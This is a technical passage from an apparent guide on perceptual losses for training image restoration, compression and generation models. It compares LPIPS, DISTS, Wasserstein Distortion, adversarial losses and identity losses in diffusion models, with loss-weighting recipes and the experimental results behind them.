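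MAD compares simple statistics of filter responses, and networks trained on it left white dots. VIF can score an output higher than its original, which is useful for judging enhanced photographs, but using it as a loss led to exaggerated contrast. CW-SSIM tolerates small shifts, and networks trained on it produced blurred enlargements and a repeating pattern in compressed pictures. NLPD was originally a metric for greyscale images, and training on it left a red tint in one compressed picture. Networks trained on absolute error, MS-SSIM or NLPD tended to produce blurred images, for the reason given in the first section.

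Denoising models trained with LPIPS or DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas. Both metrics can score leftover noise as if it were plausible fine texture.

Several of these faults don't appear in the older rating collections, so a metric could do well there without detecting them. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested the metrics on the new pictures. For each task, they ranked the 11 networks by each metric and compared the result with the human ranking. The rank correlations for LPIPS were 0.71 in denoising, 0.86 in deblurring, and 0.78 in both super-resolution and compression. For DISTS they were 0.35, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.86, in the same order. They never exceeded 0.17 for VSI or 0.13 for GMSD.

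On these pictures, the metrics that agreed best with people were also the best losses, but the test's design partly builds in that result. Nearly every metric ranked the network trained on it first. GMSD was bound to do badly, since people ranked its network last or second to last on every task. LPIPS and DISTS had an advantage because people liked their networks too, at least outside denoising.

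PieAPP, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures, is a clearer example of a good judge that makes a poor loss. On the new pictures, it agreed with 73% of individual human choices in deblurring, 74% in super-resolution and 82% in compression, compared with 79%, 77% and 83% for LPIPS. But PieAPP discards too much information to pass the recovery test, so the researchers never trained a network on it. No network in the experiment had therefore learned to exploit its weaknesses, which made its test easier than that of the 11 metrics used as losses.

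### How DISTS works

DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) uses the same kind of VGG features as LPIPS, but instead of comparing them point by point, it computes two similarities for each channel over the whole image. For the reference $x$ and the output $y$, these are

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1}, \qquad s = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}$$

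Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the channel's averages over the two images, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are its variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the channel rises and falls in the same places in both images. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The texture similarity $l$ depends only on the channel's average response, while the structure similarity $s$ also depends on where the channel responds. The DISTS score is one minus a weighted sum of all these similarities, so zero means identical images.

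Suppose a channel has the values 0, 2, 0, 2 along a row of the reference and 2, 0, 2, 0 in the output, as might happen if a striped pattern moved by one stripe. Both averages are 1, so $l$ is 1, a perfect match. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is −1, so $s$ is −1, the worst possible value. If irregular grass moved instead, the covariance and $s$ would both be near zero. If the model blurred the grass away, a channel that responds to fine edges would have an average near zero, and $l$ would also fall to near zero. DISTS therefore penalises missing texture more than texture in a new place.

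The weights determine how much more. Ding and colleagues learned them from human ratings of distorted photographs and from pairs of patches cut from the same texture, which should get a distance near zero. They kept the VGG filters fixed.

DISTS includes the image itself as an extra layer, which makes the metric injective. This layer has a minimum weight, so only an exact copy of the reference can score zero. In tests, adding the layer hardly changed the metric's agreement with ratings. On TID2013, the rank correlation rose from 0.824 to 0.825. A property that matters for optimisation can therefore have almost no effect on how well a metric performs as a judge.

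An injective map removes one way for a bad picture to get a perfect score, but a model in real training rarely gets near a perfect score. When the input lacks detail, the result depends on which of the imperfect pictures the model can produce scores best. Absolute error is injective, but it gives the best score to a blurred picture. LPIPS is not guaranteed to be injective, yet it beat every injective loss except DISTS on three of the four tasks.

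DISTS is also harder to optimise than simpler metrics. Recovering a photograph from noise takes many more steps with DISTS than with SSIM, and training slows as the texture terms get more weight. This may be one reason Ding and colleagues found that networks trained on LPIPS or DISTS converged much faster when they were first trained on absolute error.

### The same loss with six different networks

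DISTS and LPIPS differ from metrics such as VSI in several ways, so the 2020 experiment can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Zhang and colleagues kept the DISTS formula and changed only the network that supplies the features. They used VGG-16, four newer networks and a copy of VGG-16 with random weights. With each version, they trained SwinIR, a widely used super-resolution model, to enlarge pictures by a factor of four. They trained it on L1 loss for 100,000 steps, then on one of four combinations of losses for another 400,000.

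In the table below, "agreement with ratings" is the average rank correlation with human ratings on four collections. The other columns give the quality of SwinIR's pictures on a scale from 1 to 100, averaged over four no-reference metrics. On this scale, the original photographs score 64.36 and a model trained only on L1 scores 51.98.

| Features from | Agreement with ratings | DISTS-style loss alone | With L1 | With adversarial loss | With both |
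|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 58.83 | 61.80 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 56.73 | 62.12 | 62.53 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 59.16 | 61.64 | 61.11 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 | 55.10 | 61.87 | 62.05 |
| CLIP | 0.701 | 42.04 | 52.86 | 61.99 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.91 | 55.71 | 57.86 |

The random network was the worst judge but the second-best loss when used alone. It scored 57.99, well ahead of ResNet-50, the second-best judge. CLIP scored 42.04, far below plain L1. Even random filters respond to edges and texture, which may be enough to discourage blur. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a metric's accuracy as a judge doesn't reliably predict its value as a loss.

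The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. VGG-16 was the best judge and, when used alone, the best loss. With all three losses together, the order of the six networks nearly matches their order as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.89, although the five trained networks are less than two points apart. Zhang and colleagues also relied entirely on no-reference metrics, on which a model can score well without producing pictures people like, and the paper and its appendix report no test with human viewers. Of the four metrics, LIQE ranked the pictures made with the CLIP loss third of the six, while the other three put them far behind the rest. The result for the random network is a reason to test a loss before relying on it, but it's weaker evidence than the human choices in the 2020 experiment.

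Zhang and colleagues also found visible artifacts. The model trained on the VGG-16 version alone left checkerboards, fine grids of alternating lighter and darker pixels, as did the model trained on the random version. The versions based on transformers, such as CLIP, tended to produce long streaks in fine texture. These faults appeared even though all six losses include the image itself as a layer, which makes the map from images to features injective. A checkerboard may barely change a feature distance, as a later section explains. Adding L1 at a weight of 0.01 made almost no difference to the checkerboards.

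### Adding an adversarial loss

An adversarial loss greatly reduced the checkerboards and sharpened the texture. It also made the choice of perceptual loss much less important. The five versions with trained features ranged from 42.04 to 59.37 when used alone, and from 61.64 to 62.12 with an adversarial loss. The random version got worse, falling from 57.99 to 55.71. It seems the perceptual loss still has to keep the picture sensibly close to the reference, but once it does, the discriminator has more influence on the result.

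The design of the discriminator also mattered. A discriminator can score the whole image or score each region separately. With VGG-16 features and L1 in the loss, the average was 58.83 without a discriminator, 63.54 with a ResNet-50 discriminator that scored whole images, and 63.92 with one that scored regions. The ResNet-50 version also worked over a wide range of weights for the adversarial loss. A discriminator with the architecture of DINOv2, a transformer, gave good results at the usual weight, but quality collapsed when the researchers raised that weight.

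Discriminators are useful losses but poor judges. Ding and colleagues used a discriminator's output as a quality score, and its rank correlation with the ratings in the LIVE collection was only 0.37. Zhang and colleagues built metrics from the features their discriminators learned. With ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.66, about the same as with random features (0.67) and well below that with features from an ordinary image classifier (0.81). A discriminator only needs to detect the faults of the generator it's training against, whereas a judge must compare faults of many kinds.

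Ding and colleagues also trained DeblurGAN-v2, an existing deblurring model, with DISTS plus an adversarial loss at a weight of 0.001, replacing its original mix of pixel error, VGG features and adversarial loss. The average DISTS score fell from 0.22 to 0.18, and two example pictures had sharper edges and stronger contrast. This mainly shows that the combination can be trained, because the researchers measured the improvement with the metric they had trained on and didn't ask people to compare the results.

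### Newer tests with human judges

Two later experiments used human judges to compare LPIPS and simpler losses with Wasserstein Distortion, which falls between LPIPS and DISTS. It compares the average and spread of each VGG feature within a small neighbourhood around every point. With a neighbourhood of a single point, the comparison is point by point, as in LPIPS. A larger neighbourhood allows texture to move around within it, but unlike DISTS, the loss still requires each part of the picture to have the right kind of texture.

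Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024), in *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, trained an image compressor, C3, on several losses and asked people which of two compressed pictures looked more like the original. People clearly preferred the pictures from training on Wasserstein Distortion to those from LPIPS, MS-SSIM or squared pixel error. Training on LPIPS alone was unstable, so the LPIPS result is for an equal mix of LPIPS and squared error. C3 trained on Wasserstein Distortion came close to HiFiC, a compressor trained with an adversarial loss, while needing less than 1% of the computation to decode a picture. A good perceptual loss can therefore sometimes provide much of the benefit of a discriminator.

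Here Wasserstein Distortion was both the best training loss and the metric that best matched human scores. Its correlation with those scores was over 0.94, higher than that of LPIPS, DISTS or MS-SSIM. The human scores are averages for each compressor and file size, which are easier to predict than choices between individual pictures.

Özyılkan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, ran a much larger study on a different task. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as millions of soft coloured blobs, fitted to photographs so that a computer can draw the scene from new viewpoints. The usual loss, a mix of L1 and SSIM, tends to blur texture. In 39,320 comparisons by 428 people, viewers preferred Wasserstein Distortion mixed with a little of the usual loss by more than 2.3 to 1 over the usual loss alone. Including that small amount of the usual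 loss helped to avoid artifacts where the scene had few blobs or few photographs, so the finding that L1 adds almost nothing to super-resolution doesn't apply to every task.

The researchers also trained on a mix of L1, squared error, MS-SSIM and LPIPS. The mix had LPIPS scores of 0.235, 0.171 and 0.216 on three groups of scenes. The regularised Wasserstein loss, which doesn't contain LPIPS, scored better with fewer blobs, at 0.193, 0.147 and 0.206. Including a metric in a mixed loss therefore doesn't guarantee the best score on it. The comparison somewhat favours the Wasserstein loss, because that loss and the LPIPS version used for scoring both use VGG features, while the mix contained the AlexNet version.

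Ballé is an author of both papers, so an independent comparison would strengthen the case for Wasserstein Distortion. Training with it is also slower. In the splatting experiments, it took about 4.5 times as long as with the usual loss, or 2.8 times after some optimisation.

### Which loss to use for which task

For denoising, absolute error is a sensible default. People scored the results of MS-SSIM slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on any of the four tasks. A developer who wants more texture can add some LPIPS or DISTS to the loss and check smooth areas such as sky and skin for leftover noise.

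For deblurring, human judgments strongly favour LPIPS or DISTS over pixel error, with little difference between the two. A first stage of training on absolute error is worth keeping, since all the networks in the 2020 experiment had one.

For super-resolution without an adversarial loss, DISTS is the better choice, because people would prefer its results to those of LPIPS about 65% of the time. With an adversarial loss, the choice probably matters less, and a VGG feature loss with a discriminator that scores image regions is a reasonable start. Another option is to train on a learned predictor of human ratings together with a simpler loss. *Perceptual Quality Optimization of Image Super-Resolution* (2026) found that combining such a predictor with SSIM worked better than using either alone, and reports that human opinion scores were consistent with this, though PSNR fell slightly.

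For compression, LPIPS and DISTS are both well supported, and Wasserstein Distortion is worth trying if the extra training time is acceptable. LPIPS may need some added squared error to keep training stable. None of these human comparisons included image autoencoders, but the compression results are the closest guide because autoencoders also rebuild a picture from a compact code. Those results support the usual combination of L1 and LPIPS, and make DISTS and Wasserstein Distortion reasonable alternatives to test.

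## Adding the loss to training

LPIPS and ArcFace both need a finished image as input. An autoencoder or restoration network outputs one at every training step, so adding LPIPS takes only a few lines of code, and most of the work is balancing it against the other losses. A latent diffusion model normally predicts the noise in a latent, so to add an identity loss, a developer must first find a way to get a clean face out of the model during training.

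### An autoencoder or restoration network with LPIPS

The training loss is a weighted sum of up to four terms:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{pix}} L_{\text{pix}} + \lambda_{\text{LPIPS}} L_{\text{LPIPS}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{lat}} L_{\text{lat}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pix}}$ is the absolute or squared pixel error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial loss. The term $L_{\text{lat}}$ appears only in autoencoders, where it keeps the latents in a regular range that a second model can learn easily. Each $\lambda$ is a loss weight that the developer sets. *VIVAT* (2025), a paper on artifacts in autoencoders, lists the same four terms for modern training.

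A typical procedure has six steps:

1. Load LPIPS with VGG features and freeze VGG's own weights. Leave gradient computation switched on, because the gradient has to pass through VGG to reach the output image. Scale both images to the range from −1 to 1.
2. Train on pixel error alone until the outputs are accurate but blurred. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 steps of L1 for super-resolution. Autoencoder recipes often skip this stage and start with L1 and LPIPS together.
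3. Add LPIPS and keep the pixel term. With L1 at a weight of 1, an LPIPS weight between 0.1 and 1 is a reasonable start.
4. Measure the gradient of each term on a few batches of images and correct the loss weights.
5. Add the adversarial loss last. *Transfusion* (2024), which describes a model that generates both text and images, waits 50,000 steps before adding it to the autoencoder's loss.
6. Repeat the last stage with several adversarial weights, and compare the pictures as well as the scores.

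For step 5, *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) recommends waiting for at least one epoch, or one pass through all the training images, and reports that longer waits generally led to better reconstructions. A likely reason is that a discriminator can easily tell very poor early outputs from photographs, so its gradient contains little information about fine detail.

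The optimiser settings vary less than the loss weights. *Epsilon-VAE* (2024) trains its autoencoder for one million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, reached gradually over the first 5,000 steps. *Synth²* (2024) uses the same learning rate for 500,000 steps, with 256 images per step and a 10,000-step warm-up.

Dropping the pixel term in step 3 can cause artifacts. *HQ-VAE* (2024) found them in its output after replacing squared error with LPIPS alone. The paper hypothesizes that the cause is VGG's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small block of the grid, so the gradient may not reach every pixel. Randomly padding, trimming and shrinking both images before computing LPIPS reduced the artifacts, presumably because different pixels then fell into each block.

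### What a loss weight means

Training steps depend on the gradients of the losses, not on their values. Adding 100 to a loss makes it the largest number in the training log but has no effect on the model. The influence of a loss is its weight multiplied by the length of its gradient. The table shows this for made-up but plausible gradients at the last layer of a decoder.

| Term | Loss weight | Gradient length | Influence |
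|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LPIPS | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The weights are 1 for L1, 0.1 for LPIPS and 0.5 for the adversarial loss. LPIPS still has two and a half times as much influence as L1. The adversarial loss has a tenth as much influence as L1, and would need a weight of 5 to match it.

Small choices in the code can greatly change the length of a loss's gradient. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a pixel loss that adds up the errors has a gradient 196,608 times as long as one that averages them. The gradient also depends on the type of error. At a pixel that is off by 0.2, the slope of the squared error is 0.4 and the slope of the absolute error is 1. When the pixel is off by 0.02, the slopes are 0.04 and 1. The influence of squared error therefore fades as the outputs improve, so a weight that suits the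 start of training may be far too low by the end.

These recipes commonly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Doubling all the loss weights therefore changes almost nothing, and only their ratios matter.

Developers can't simply copy a loss weight from a paper. The adversarial weight is 0.5 in *Epsilon-VAE* and *Transfusion*, 0.01 in *Synth²*, 0.005 in *Generative Refinement Networks for Visual Synthesis* (2026) and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations* (2025). The highest is a billion times the lowest. Adding up errors instead of averaging them could explain a factor of about 200,000, so other differences in the code or networks must also contribute.

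Within a single codebase, a much smaller change in the adversarial weight can matter. *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations* tested weights up to ten times the one it chose. A small weight sharpened the texture and lowered the average L1 error. Larger weights made fur look even sharper, but they also added content that was not in the original, distorted shapes, and raised the L1 error above that of the model with no adversarial loss. In *Generative Refinement Networks for Visual Synthesis*, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.02 improved rFVD (a score for reconstructed video where lower is better) from 48.6 to 28.6, but lowered PSNR from 34.05 to 33.73 decibels. The paper chose 0.005 as a compromise.

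Another approach is to search over all the loss weights at once, but any score used to guide the search is then no longer a held-out metric. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) chose its weights based on reconstruction quality, use of the latent codes, Inception Score and FID. Inception Score uses a classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the generated images are. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the feature statistics of generated images with those of real images, and lower is better.

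The names and reported weights of loss terms can also be misleading. The "ID" term in *Transfusion*, which has a weight of 0.2, compares general image features from a network called MoCo, not faces. Esser and colleagues reported a weight of 0.25 for one of their latent terms, then discovered that a bug had made the code ignore it, so all their models had trained with a weight of 1.

### The adaptive weight in VQGAN

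Esser and colleagues designed a way to set the adversarial weight automatically. Their autoencoder, VQGAN, builds its latent from a learned list of codes. They replaced its squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, added a discriminator that scores patches, and recomputed the adversarial weight during training:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{G_L} L_{\text{rec}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{G_L} L_{\text{adv}} \rVert + \delta}$$

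The numerator is the length of the gradient of the perceptual reconstruction loss at $G_L$, the last layer of the decoder. The denominator is the length of the adversarial loss's gradient at the same layer, plus $\delta$ = 0.000001 to prevent division by zero. Using only the last layer keeps the extra computation small.

Suppose the reconstruction gradient has length 0.30 and the adversarial gradient 0.06. The formula gives the adversarial loss a weight of 5, which scales its gradient to 0.30 as well. If the adversarial gradient later grows to 1.5, the weight drops to 0.2 and the scaled gradient is still 0.30. But if the adversarial gradient shrinks to 0.00001, the weight jumps to about 27,000, and a near-zero gradient gets almost as much influence as the reconstruction loss. An upper limit on the weight prevents this.

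Later papers found little benefit in the adaptive weight. *LiteVAE* (2024) got slightly better results with a constant weight and found that the adaptive one left the gradients less balanced. *Epsilon-VAE* also found no benefit and fixed the weights of both LPIPS and the adversarial loss at 0.5. A constant weight is the simpler default, but the adaptive formula is still a quick way to find a starting value. A developer can compute the weight on a few batches after the warm-up, then test that value and some smaller ones.

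Choosing which features the perceptual loss compares involves a similar compromise. *LiteVAE* replaced LPIPS with a loss on VGG features taken just before the activation step, which sets negative values to zero. This considerably improved the FID of the reconstructions but lowered their PSNR.

### A diffusion model with an identity loss

During training, a latent diffusion model receives a noisy latent $z_t = a_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, where $z_0$ is the clean latent of a training photograph and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. As the noise level $t$ rises, $a_t$ falls and $\sigma_t$ grows. The model predicts the noise, and from its prediction $\hat{\varepsilon}$ a developer can estimate the clean latent:

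$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t \hat{\varepsilon}}{a_t}$$

The decoder turns this estimate into an image, which a face recogniser can score. However, the estimate is accurate only at low noise, because any error in $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is multiplied by $\sigma_t / a_t$. This factor is 0.33 when $a_t$ = 0.95 and $\sigma_t$ = 0.31, but about 10 when $a_t$ = 0.10 and $\sigma_t$ = 0.995, so the same error in $\hat{\varepsilon}$ shifts the estimate about 30 times as far.

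Even a perfectly trained model gives a blurred estimate at high noise, because the estimate that minimises squared error is again the average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one. If the face could be turned left or right, the average is a double image that a recogniser may not match to anyone.

The training procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a finished diffusion model. Freeze it, except for the layers that take in the reference face or a small set of added layers.
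2. Choose a reference photo that differs from the training target, to discourage copy-paste, and compute its embedding with a frozen recogniser.
3. Get a clean latent by one of the methods below and decode it with the frozen decoder.
4. Align and crop the face for the recogniser. Each pixel of the crop is a weighted average of pixels in the full image, so the gradient can pass through this step. (*WithAnyone*, which the next section but one covers, takes the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth from the training photograph.)
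5. Compute the identity loss. If there is no detectable face, skip the identity loss for that example and record the failure.
6. Add the identity loss to the ordinary diffusion loss, $L = L_{\text{diff}} + \lambda_{\text{id}} L_{\text{id}}$, and set $\lambda_{\text{id}}$ by comparing gradients.

The methods for step 3 differ mainly in how many runs of the diffusion model must stay in memory. To compute a gradient through a run, the computer normally has to store the features from every layer. Suppose this takes 6 GB for one run of the diffusion model and 4 GB for the decoder and recogniser together. Back-propagating through one run would then take 10 GB, through four runs 28 GB, and through all 50 steps of a sampling process 304 GB. Gradient checkpointing saves most of this memory by storing only some features and recomputing the rest, which makes training slower.

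### Applying the identity loss only at low noise

*PortraitBooth* (2023), a method for personalised portraits, applies the identity loss only when the noise level is low enough for a good estimate of the clean image. This approach requires the least computation. The ordinary diffusion loss already uses the same run of the model, so the identity loss adds only the decoder and recogniser.

The disadvantage is that the input still shows the face at low noise. With $a_t$ = 0.95, the noisy latent consists mostly of the target photograph, so the model can get a low identity loss by preserving that face without using the reference. When the finished model generates a portrait from pure noise, it has no such face to preserve. The identity loss also does not directly correct the high-noise steps, which largely determine the pose and the overall shape of the face.

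### Generating a complete face in a few steps

*PuLID* (2024) solves this problem by generating a complete picture during training. Alongside ordinary diffusion training, a second branch starts from pure noise and uses a fast version of the model to finish a picture in four steps. The recogniser scores the finished face, and the gradient goes back through the sampling steps. Because this branch starts from noise, any likeness to the person has to come from the reference. It also compares pictures made with and without the reference face, to keep the new identity from changing the rest of the picture.

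Four runs of the diffusion model need far less memory than 50 runs, but in the example above they still need about three times as much as one run. The method also needs a good few-step model. The identity loss improves the pictures that model generates, so a developer who plans to use a slower sampler should check that the loss improves that sampler's pictures too.

### Back-propagating through the last sampling steps

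A third approach runs the normal sampler but computes the gradient for only part of the process. If each step computes $z_{t-1} = f_\theta(z_t, t)$ with the same network weights $\theta$, the full gradient of the loss is a sum over all $T$ steps:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(z_t, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

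Each term measures how changing the weights at one step would affect the final picture. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which can use the whole sum. A variant called DRaFT-K takes less computation because it keeps only the terms for the last K steps and treats everything before them as fixed. Even K = 1 worked well in the paper's experiments. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished picture several times and averages the resulting gradients to get a less random one.

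ReFL, from *ImageReward* (2023), stops a 40-step sampler at a random step between 30 and 40. It then estimates the clean image in one step and back-propagates only through that step. ReFL trains the model at more noise levels than DRaFT-1 does, but the image it scores may be slightly less finished.

Both methods come from work on reward fine-tuning with predictors of human preference, but an identity score can replace the predictor. UMO, also covered in the later section on faces, uses this kind of training for pictures with several people. Both methods use little memory, but each example still needs dozens of runs of the model to reach the last steps. The missing terms also bias the gradient. If the early steps determine the width of the jaw and the last step only the texture of the skin, the gradient for the last step mainly corrects the skin. The early steps still change somewhat because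 all steps share the same weights, but not necessarily in the right direction.

| Method | Model runs per example | Runs in memory | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise only | 1 | 1 | The input already shows the target face |
| Four-step sampling | 4 | 4 | The loss scores a faster model's pictures |
| DRaFT-K with 50 steps | 50 | K | The gradient leaves out earlier steps |
| ReFL | 31 to 41 | 1 | The gradient covers one late estimate |

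The low-noise method is a good first attempt because it is the easiest to add to existing training code. The developer should then test likeness on portraits generated from pure noise, since a falling training loss may only mean that the model preserves the input better. If these portraits don't improve, the most direct remedy is four-step sampling when a fast model is available, and DRaFT or ReFL when one isn't. All three give the model more opportunity to exploit the recogniser. The KL penalty described in a later section is meant to limit this.

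### Perceptual losses on latents

Decoding every latent just to compute LPIPS takes a lot of compute. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and the latent has four channels, the latent has 16,384 values, or 48 times fewer. But ordinary LPIPS can't use latents as input, because its classifier was trained on colour photographs.

In *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a VGG-style classifier on latents and calibrated its features on BAPPS, the same human judgements that LPIPS uses. When they optimised a latent directly to match a target, this loss left visible artifacts. They fixed this by applying the same random changes, such as shifts and cutouts, to both latents at every step. The resulting loss, E-LatentLPIPS, helped them train a one-step generator to reproduce the outputs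 of a slower diffusion model.

*MILO* (Çoğalan, Bemana and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller network that can score either images or latents. The network predicts a mask $M$, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and are high where people would notice an error. The raw score is the absolute difference between the two inputs, multiplied by $M$ at each point and then averaged. For images of 512 by 384 pixels, MILO takes 3.94 milliseconds and LPIPS takes 18.97. On latents, MILO takes 2.16 milliseconds, not including encoding.

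Çoğalan and colleagues trained MILO without new human ratings. They distorted photographs in known ways and labelled each one with the average score from four existing metrics, including modified versions of LPIPS and DISTS. On PIPAL, a dataset that includes images with faults made by neural networks, the latent version of MILO had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for LPIPS.

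As a training loss, MILO uses its mask in two phases that blend into each other:

$$L = \text{mean}\big[(1-\alpha)(1-M)\,|x-\hat{x}| + \alpha M\,|x-\hat{x}|\big]$$

The value of $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the areas where errors are hard to see and then those where they are obvious. Çoğalan and colleagues tested this on images with Restormer, an existing restoration network. For heavy noise, LPIPS fell from 0.169 with plain L1 to 0.126 with MILO, while SSIM stayed almost the same. For motion blur, LPIPS fell from 0.144 to 0.129 and PSNR rose by half a decibel. The PSNR gain is more independent evidence than the drop in LPIPS, because MILO's training labels came partly from a version of LPIPS.

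The experiments also add to the evidence that a more accurate metric isn't necessarily a better loss. Training MILO on a million photographs instead of 10,000, with fewer distortions of each, lowered its rank correlation on PIPAL from 0.71 to 0.69. But the version trained on more photographs worked better as a loss for denoising, with an LPIPS of 0.134 instead of 0.153.

### Steering a finished model without training

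A score can also influence a diffusion model while it generates a picture, with no change to the model's weights. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *h-Edit*, use this for image editing, including face swaps. At each sampling step, the method does the following:

1. Compute the next latent as usual, with a correction that preserves the parts of the original picture that shouldn't change.
2. Estimate the clean image from that latent.
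3. Score the estimate, for example by its identity similarity to a reference face.
4. Move the latent slightly in the direction that improves the score.

In symbols, the update is

$$z_{t-1} = z_{t-1}^{\text{base}} + \gamma\, \nabla \log h(z_{t-1}^{\text{base}},\, t-1)$$

where $z_{t-1}^{\text{base}}$ is the result of the first step, $h$ is higher for images with the desired property, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Step 4 can run several times before sampling continues. To combine goals, such as a new face and a new style, the method adds their gradients.

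In theory, this process samples images in proportion to how likely the original model is to produce them, multiplied by how well they meet the goal. The first factor is supposed to keep the result realistic. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues have to approximate this. The theory requires the average score of all the clean images that fit the noisy latent, but they score the average of those images, which is blurred at high noise. Identity losses in training have the same weakness.

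Steering makes it easy to try out a score, since a developer can change the score or its strength without retraining. But it adds computation for every generated image, because each correction needs a gradient through the scoring network, usually through the diffusion model, and also through the decoder if the scoring network takes images as input.

Scoring the latent directly avoids running the decoder. Çoğalan and colleagues used MILO this way to steer DiffBIR, a restoration system that normally decodes the latent at each step and measures squared error. On super-resolution, three no-reference metrics improved, with MUSIQ rising from 68.9 to 70.1. On faces, all three got worse, with TOPIQ falling from 0.76 to 0.69. The researchers thought the faces looked better, with more natural wrinkles and facial hair, but confirming this would require a blind comparison by other viewers.

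### LPIPS in the pixel-space generators of 2026

Some recent generators avoid the latent problem altogether by predicting the clean image directly in pixels, so LPIPS needs no decoder.

In *PixelGen*, Ma, Xu and Zhang (2026) added two perceptual losses to such a model. One was LPIPS with VGG features, at a weight of 0.1. The other, at a weight of 0.01, compares features from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images and responds more to objects and layout. They trained each version for 200,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the table below, precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the model's range of outputs covers.

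| Training loss | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without perceptual losses | 23.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With LPIPS | 10.00 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| With LPIPS and DINOv2 | 7.46 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| With both, except at the noisiest 30% of steps | 7.53 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

LPIPS accounts for most of the improvement in FID, but it also lowers recall, which means less variety. At high noise, many different photographs fit the input, and a perceptual loss pushes the prediction towards the features of just one of them. Switching off the losses at the noisiest steps restored some of the variety with almost no increase in FID. Switching them off for the noisiest 60% raised FID to 10.72 without improving recall any further.

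The best LPIPS weight depends on whether FID or recall matters more. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 improved FID from 10.00 to 9.36, but Ma and colleagues chose 0.1 because its recall was higher (0.59 versus 0.58). At a weight of 1.0, both scores were worse than at 0.1.

In a longer run, a larger PixelGen model reached an FID of 5.11 after 80 epochs, better than the 5.90 that REPA, a strong latent model, reached after 800. Neither result used classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the label or prompt during sampling. With guidance, REPA had the better FID, at 1.42 against PixelGen's 1.83.

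*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* found a similar benefit for its one-step model. LPIPS lowered its FID from 9.56 to 5.62, and adding a perceptual loss based on ConvNeXt-V2, a newer classifier, lowered it further to 3.53. The LPIPS loss had a weight of 0.4 and the ConvNeXt-V2 loss a weight of 0.1, and both losses applied only below 80% of the maximum noise level. The code randomly cropped both images and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels before computing the losses.

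The evidence for these gains comes from automatic scores rather than human ratings. The one-step paper relies on FID and Inception Score, and the PixelGen ablations add only precision and recall. PixelGen's example pictures look sharper with LPIPS, but FID may exaggerate the benefit because its features, like the VGG features used in LPIPS, come from a classifier trained on ImageNet.

Ma and colleagues left out an adversarial loss because it can make training unstable. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) later added one to finished pixel models, including PixelGen, and reports better quality scores and more accurate fine detail. The loss didn't help the two latent models it tested, even when the discriminator scored their decoded images. The share of fine detail rose only from 2.2% to 2.3% in one and fell from 2.1% to 1.9% in the other. A frozen decoder seems to limit how much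 the loss can correct.

Perceptual losses on pixels are also used in released products. Photoroom's *PRX Pixel*, an open-source image model, uses both LPIPS and DINOv2 losses because the company found that pixel error alone didn't produce coherent images. The evidence is weaker for restoration. *SPGSR* (2026), a paper on one-step super-resolution, points out that good results in image generation don't establish that a model restores a damaged picture faithfully. When restoring a photograph of a cat, for example, a model has to reproduce that cat's whiskers rather than invent plausible ones, as a generator can.

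## How models lower LPIPS without looking better

In human tests of deblurring, super-resolution and compression, people preferred the results of networks trained on LPIPS to those of networks trained on pixel error, so a lower LPIPS often comes with a better picture. But LPIPS responds very weakly to some changes that people can see and very strongly to some that they can't, so training can lower the score through invisible changes while leaving visible flaws. Even if a similarity score had neither fault, the outputs with the best average score wouldn't look like natural photographs as a group when the input leaves details open.

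### Patterns that cost almost nothing

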